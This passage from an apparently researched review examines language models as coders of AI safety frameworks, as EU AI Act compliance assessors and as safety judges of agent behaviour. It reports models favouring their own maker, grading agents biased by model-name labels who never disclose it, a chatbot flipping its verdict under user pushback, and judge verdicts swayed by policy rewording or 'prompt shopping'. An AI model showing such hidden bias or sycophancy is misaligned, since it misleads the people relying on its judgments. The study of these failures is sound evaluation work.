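| Three repeat runs with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Opus 5.5 with the final labels | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the final labels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Agreement was excellent on whether and how a commitment had changed. It was much lower on whether the company had announced the change, falling below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions. Only 33 of the 50 sampled rows required this choice, so the estimates are imprecise, with intervals from about 0.3 to 0.8. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced".

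The difference in silence between weakenings and strengthenings depends on this distinction, so it is less certain than the finding that most changed commitments became weaker. In the sample, the share of weakenings was 78% and 77% under the two other Claude models' labels, compared with 85% under the final labels.

The repeat runs had also disagreed with Zhu's earlier decisions. They used "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had, and agreement on announcements was only about 0.7 across all rows. Zhu reread all 249 rows on which any run had disagreed. Fresh copies of Claude then labelled the same rows without seeing anyone's answers, and Zhu reviewed the 92 rows where their labels differed from the revised ones.

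These two steps changed 19 labels for materiality, 43 for outcome and 125 for announcement. Some of the changed rows were in the group Zhu had accepted after the spot check. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a new assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. The labels for this requirement changed from "removed" and "silent" to "weakened" and "partially announced" because Zhu decided that the regular risk reports in version 3.0 were a looser replacement.

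The effect on the main results was uneven:

| Result | Before the re-examination | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments that became weaker | 77% | 75% |
| Silent, strict reading | 67% | 64% |
| Silent, lenient reading | 53% | 30% |

The first two results barely changed, but the lenient rate fell by almost half. The 30% therefore depends heavily on how specific a company's general remark must be to count as mentioning a particular change. After the re-examination, the repeat runs agreed with the final labels at about 0.85 on announcements. This agreement was expected because Zhu had reconsidered every disputed row, often in the runs' favour, so it isn't independent confirmation.

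None of these checks measures accuracy, which requires a comparison with correct answers. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and made the final decision on every disputed row. All the other coders were Claude models, which may share misunderstandings. If Zhu and all three repeat runs made the same mistake on a row, the row never entered the group of 249. A separate human reader might have caught details such as the overlooked "can" in Google DeepMind's threshold.

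The checks also could not detect any commitments that Claude missed, because the repeat runs only labeled the commitments on the original list. The studies of US regulations by Fan and Yao and by Spangher and colleagues have the same gap.

Zhu acknowledges that the study's most serious limitation is the lack of an independent human coder, and has released the sample of 50 so that others can label it. Two people labeling it separately could provide the first estimate of accuracy, but they would need a larger sample to settle the announcement labels.

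No published benchmark appears to consist of individual sentences from safety frameworks that people have labelled as firm or not. One of the two closest resources, AGORA's archive entry for *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, has a summary and tags for the document as a whole. In the other, Wang and colleagues judged whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, not how firmly the promises were worded.

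### Should the present tense count as "must"?

Zhu puts statements of present practice at the top level of the scale, alongside "must" and "will", so "We test every model before release" is rated as strong as "We will test every model before release". Zhu reasons that a policy describes how a company operates, so readers will take a statement of practice as a standing commitment.

This avoids an error that keyword searches make, and that GPT-4o made when it failed to recognise duties stated without a modal word. If a company replaced "we will test" with "we test", most readers would not think it was now free to stop testing, so treating such changes as weakenings would produce many false alarms.

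But, as with the safety training in ESGU-Bench, a description of a current practice can be true without promising that the practice will continue. If a company stops the practice, its description is out of date, but whether it has also broken a commitment depends on how readers were entitled to understand the document. Zhu's reading is stronger when the law requires a company to follow its published framework, because the company can't easily dismiss the framework as a mere description, and weaker when the framework is voluntary.

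The rule can also make vague text look stronger than it is. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required plans for security audits and said, "We expect this to include" independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by well-known experts. The closest text Zhu found is in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which says that controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". This present-tense wording ranks higher on the scale than "expect to", but it omits much of the detail about who would test what. A model that compared only strength would report an improvement. Zhu avoids this mistake by labelling the change "relocated".

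A separate label for current practice would help here, as it would in ESGU-Bench. An analyst could then compare the results when present-tense statements are counted at the top level with the results when they are counted one level down. Zhu doesn't report how much the results would change. The share of weakenings would probably change less than a count of firm commitments in a single version, because many changes, such as Microsoft's switch from six months to twelve, would keep their labels either way.

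### Claude as a reader of Anthropic's policy

All the models in Zhu's study were made by Anthropic, and two of the twelve pairs came from Anthropic's policy. Studies of other tasks suggest that models sometimes favour the companies that made them.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had judge models rate how favourable the answers were. They then estimated how much more positive a company's models were about its own controversies, adjusting for differences between stories, models, judges and questions. On a scale from –1 to 1, where 0 means no favouritism, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. At each of the four companies with an effect, the newest model showed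 the least favouritism.

When the same experiment used models as judges, they did not favour answers from their own company's models. However, the researchers had not told the judges which model wrote each answer. This result may not hold for safety frameworks, because a coder usually knows which company wrote the one it is reading.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether model names bias graders. They gave coding agents sets of four answers and asked them to pick the best in each set. One model had written all four answers, but each was randomly labelled as the work of a different model. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. An agent using GPT-5.4 preferred the GPT-4o label on general questions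 but not on proofs.

This preference could partly reflect a belief that one model is more capable, although the agents' own capability ratings didn't explain the pattern. In messages users would see, the agents never said that the labels had affected their choices. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers.

Neither experiment involved coding a policy document, so the evidence gives a reason to check Zhu's study for bias but doesn't show that it is biased. In that study, Claude coded 88% of Anthropic's changed commitments as "weakened", "removed" or "relocated", compared with 67% for the other companies, so it did not avoid negative labels for Anthropic. On the lenient reading, however, 24% of Anthropic's material changes were silent, compared with 35% for the other companies that published an account. Anthropic may have explained more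 of its changes, or Claude may have given it more credit for general remarks.

In the re-examination, Zhu changed about ten rows from "partially announced" to "announced", most of them concerning Anthropic's version 3.0. Zhu gave reasons based on the codebook, so the changes may be correct. But they came after Claude had disagreed with the earlier labels, and they made Anthropic look slightly more open.

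The obvious test is to have models from several companies code the same rows. If only Claude treated Anthropic's general remarks as announcements, that would be evidence of bias. Hiding company names would help less than it did for Betley and colleagues, since a model would probably recognise Anthropic's policy from its structure and special terms. A tester could instead present one invented revision under different companies' names. Zhu ran neither test, and the fresh copies of Claude that worked "blind" to the earlier labels could still see whose framework they were reading.

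### Automated monitoring in practice

Commercial services already use language models to track company policies. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and 9,467 provisions, mostly from documents such as privacy policies and terms of service, and rates the severity of changes. It also covers some safety frameworks. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* page labels a provision from Anthropic's policy "High confidence", with a note that a model produced the analysis and that it was "not read by a person". The page gives no accuracy figures for the label.

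In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated Frontier Governance Framework "now leads with" an article on cybersecurity. The comparison below the summary shows that only the list of suggested articles under "Keep reading" had changed. The service rated the change as low-severity, so the false alarm probably did little harm.

The same record compares only eight sentences, so the service was apparently monitoring the web page that introduces the framework instead of the framework itself. If so, OpenAI could have replaced the full document without triggering an alert.

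Zhu found nine files that companies had swapped for altered copies without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But Meta had deleted "match or" from the scope of its framework, so it no longer covered models that equal the most advanced ones, only those that exceed them. Zhu could detect this by comparing the full text of the stored files, and the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower also records edits that companies haven't announced. A program can find such edits reliably without a language model, so the model can be used for the harder task of judging whether an edit matters.

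## Compliance verdicts: models as assessors under AI law

To decide whether a company complies with a rule, an assessor reads what the company says it does and judges whether that is enough. A mistake in the reading carries over into the verdict. Suppose a rule requires a test before every release, and a company's documentation says, "We test our models where appropriate." A language model that reads this as a firm commitment will conclude that the company complies, even though the wording lets the company skip tests it considers unnecessary.

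Small error rates also compound. If a model reads nine passages in ten correctly and a verdict depends on five passages, it will read all five correctly only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Some misreadings won't affect the verdict, so the share of correct verdicts could be higher. But a test that scores only the verdict can't show which step went wrong.

### Documentation by a model, scores by lawyers

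The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. A provider must assess whether such a system meets requirements such as those for data quality and human oversight before selling it. By some estimates, an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, so companies and regulators have good reason to give part of the job to a language model.

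Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested how well models do it. Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, and paying experts to write some would have cost too much. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about invented systems, in three steps:

1. It described AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including traffic control, exam supervision and dismissing employees.
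2. It took one of five articles of the Act and wrote a "compliance profile" specifying whether and how the system would breach that article.
3. It wrote the documentation that a provider might submit under the article, following the profile without saying whether the system complied.

A third of the excerpts were meant to show compliance. Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, then scored the excerpts without seeing the profiles. Each excerpt received scores from three of them, on a scale from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

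The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. One excerpt got scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one strict and one lenient, and alpha would be 0.786 without them.

The gold label was the median of the three scores. The table compares it with the scores of ten models, which received the same excerpts and the text of the relevant article. Weighted kappa penalises an error by the square of its size, so scoring a 1 as a 5 carries sixteen times the penalty of scoring a 4 as a 5.

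| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
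| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. On average, five models were more lenient than the experts, giving higher scores, and five were stricter. Some of the lenient models erred almost entirely upwards. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 65 excerpts too high and only two too low.

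Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" lowered its scores but did not make it better at telling good systems from bad ones. Its average excess fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722.

Marino and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace one of the annotators. A model passed if its scores were closer to the other annotators' scores than the replaced annotator's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. All ten models are at least a year old, so the strongest current ones may do better.

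### Was any of the documentation empty?

The benchmark deliberately excludes plausible but empty documentation. When prompting for the compliance profiles, the researchers ruled out breaches that consist of "lies or missing details" in the documentation, and for the excerpts they asked for "a substantive, rather than a cursory, set of facts". This made sense because they wanted flaws in the systems rather than the paperwork, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can spot an empty commitment.

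One published excerpt describes SafeRoute, an invented system that predicts traffic hazards. According to the documentation, less than 12% of the incident reports used to build it came from outlying districts, which contain about 35% of the roads. Risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average, and the provider's attempts to correct this only partly worked. The experts gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for compliance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3.

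In the SafeRoute excerpt, the assessor has to weigh a flaw that the provider measured and disclosed. If the provider had written only "We took appropriate steps to detect and reduce bias," the assessor would have to notice what was missing. A model that does well on the excerpt might still give that sentence a high score.

Some excerpts do have gaps. One expert complained that SafeRoute's documentation didn't discuss the effect of the corrections. But nobody varied the amount of detail systematically. A simple test would be to take the excerpts that the experts scored 5, replace their figures and named procedures with general assurances, and check whether the models' scores fall.

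### Twelve compliance checkers

Many websites offer to check whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, selected 12 tools from 45 candidates: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two programs that analyse technical material. The researchers classify only the two chatbots as using AI, so most of their results concern tools that apply fixed rules.

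They wrote six test cases to cover the main branches of the Act:

| Test case | Category under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software that reads employees' emotions | Prohibited |
| Software that screens job applications | High-risk |
| A shop's customer service chatbot | Transparency duties |
| A general-purpose model offered to other developers | General-purpose AI |
| An email spam filter | Minimal risk |
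| A model used only for research | Outside the Act |

The study gives no accuracy rate. Tao and colleagues did not set definitive correct answers for every output, because the applicable law can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. They do describe individual errors. One questionnaire classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies only to law enforcement. Given the same case and prompt, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

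In another conversation, a chatbot changed its verdict from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new verdict was correct, but a chatbot that changes its verdict this easily might also change a correct one.

None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's information was complete and consistent. A questionnaire only applies rules to the user's answers, and the user has to interpret the questions, so someone who misunderstands "biometric identification" can get a wrong verdict even if the program works correctly.

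The tools were also better at identifying a system's risk category than at checking the requirements that come with it. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems and include all five articles tested in AIReg-Bench. A few multiple-choice answers can't provide the evidence these articles require.

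The study measured hedging in 48 reports, one from each of the eight questionnaires for each test case. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained at least one of 213 hedging expressions, with averages for individual tools ranging from 34% to 92%. According to one report, for example, some obligations "may apply directly or indirectly". The count doesn't distinguish evasive wording from conditions that are part of the law. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, identify the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer. Because all eight questionnaires follow fixed rules, these figures don't show how often language models hedge their verdicts.

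Strong words such as "must", "should" or "need" were not much more helpful, since 168 of the 220 sentences with them contained no instruction. Most of those 168 named a duty without explaining how to fulfil it.

### When the policy changes its wording

A reliable assessor should reach the same verdict under two policies that differ in wording but not in meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on models that judge the behaviour of AI agents. Each model read a six-point safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

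The researchers then reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, using synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same as the old one. Models sometimes change their answers even when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the researchers subtracted this noise:

excess changes = verdicts changed by rewording − verdicts changed on identical reruns

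The table's three middle columns show excess changes in percentage points. The last column shows the share of all verdicts that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

| Model | Identical reruns | Same meaning, all rewordings | Same meaning, exceptions moved | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Strict policy becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 61.5% |
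| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0% |

The models clearly respond to meaning. When the policy became lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe". The lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while rewording alone changed at most about 8%. For whole policies, these figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The lenient policy also told the models to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, which is a much stronger signal than a changed verb.

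Their conclusion fits the single-verb change better. For DeepSeek and Gemini, rewording the policy without changing its meaning affected more verdicts than weakening "must not" to "should avoid", though only slightly more for Gemini. That is worrying for anyone who uses a model to compare versions of a safety framework, where replacing "will" with "may" can be the most important edit. But a small effect isn't necessarily an error, because an agent that has clearly done what it "must not" do has also done what it "should avoid".

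A model can give consistent verdicts on repeat runs, as Claude did when it coded safety frameworks, and still be sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku changed only 0.7% of its verdicts when it reassessed the same policy, but rewording the policy raised that rate by 3.6 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the test, showed no excess changes. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts occurred in clear-cut cases after a rewording that preserved the meaning. That share includes random changes, which could account for all of it. But random changes are a problem in themselves, since two identical runs of the model disagreed about one time in sixteen.

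Even adding irrelevant details to the policy (a version number and review notes) changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four smaller models' verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". These figures include noise, but they matter for monitoring because every new version of a policy has a new version number.

### When the question changes its wording

Judges have begun asking chatbots what legal texts mean. In an insurance case, the US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) examined how much the answers depend on how the question is phrased in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes". Another asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered.

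Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. The test was harsher than ordinary use, because some wordings contained double negatives, which confuse people too, and most of the models were small. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were still unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4 was much more consistent than most models, giving the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes.

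GPT-4 also came closest to the answers ordinary people gave about the same disputes in an earlier study. With the most favourable wording and cut-off, its answers predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and the policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the claim.

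Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. Either a company assessing its own documentation or a critic looking for violations could do this.

Other studies also find unstable legal judgments, though mostly in older or smaller models:

- Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their minds about who should win a case when they got exactly the same question again.
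- In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of five open models' verdicts on European human rights cases, with 30 cases per model.
- *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law and other fields, and found that high accuracy on one phrasing did not guarantee steady answers across phrasings.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, apply written rules to Korean customer service conversations. Five of the six were highly consistent on repeat runs, with a kappa of at least 0.85. But agreement between models from different companies was only 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when they were in Korean. Having the models explain their reasoning before giving a verdict raised agreement to 0.78 for the English rules and 0.64 for the Korean ones.

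The most encouraging result concerns moral questions rather than legal ones. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models kept the same judgment in at least 90% of cases when the wording changed. But when they answered hard cases without extended reasoning, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so they could not all have been right.

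Newer models can also introduce new problems. *Judge AI* (2026) used newer models to repeat an experiment on judicial decisions, and half of those that could read the full case files showed a "sympathy effect" absent from the original experiment. A model assessing compliance might similarly favour a company that presents itself well.

### Dividing the work with human reviewers

According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters of using models for legal interpretation argue that models make it cheap, fast and more consistent. The argument about speed is strong. At the expected 20 minutes per score, the experts in AIReg-Bench needed about 120 hours to assess short excerpts against one article each. A regulator responsible for thousands of systems can't spend that much time on all of them, so many documents may go unread unless a model reads them.

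The argument about consistency is weaker. A model can be equally strict with every document, whereas lawyers may differ in strictness, and an analyst who has measured the model's strictness can adjust for it. But this works only while the model, the prompt and the text of the rule stay the same.

The evidence supports using models to search and sort. A model can find and quote the passages that bear on each requirement, and list the requirements for which it found nothing. A person can quickly check the quotations against the document. People should make any decision with serious consequences, such as a fine or a public accusation, because more than half of a model's flags can be wrong even when they save an analyst most of the reading.

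Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the documents the model approves. In AIReg-Bench, o3-mini scored 65 excerpts too high, and reviewers who read only the low-scoring excerpts would have missed many of these errors.

Asking the question in several ways and using models from different companies helps with borderline cases. In Weng and colleagues' test, rewording the policy affected different cases for different models, with less than 20% overlap between any two. A second model may therefore expose a verdict that depended on wording, and a person can then settle the disagreement. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they may share a misreading.

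People also have to decide what vague legal standards require. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns parts of the AI Act into 43 criteria that a program can check, and publishes every threshold so that others can dispute it. The program can apply the thresholds consistently, but somebody has to choose them. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) likewise states that its tool neither certifies a system nor replaces a legal expert.

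A model assessing compliance should be able to answer that the documentation doesn't give enough information. AIReg-Bench's five-point scale has no such option, so a 3 can mean either that a system has a known flaw or that the documentation is too vague to judge. In the first case, a regulator would ask the provider to fix the system, and in the second, to supply the missing facts.
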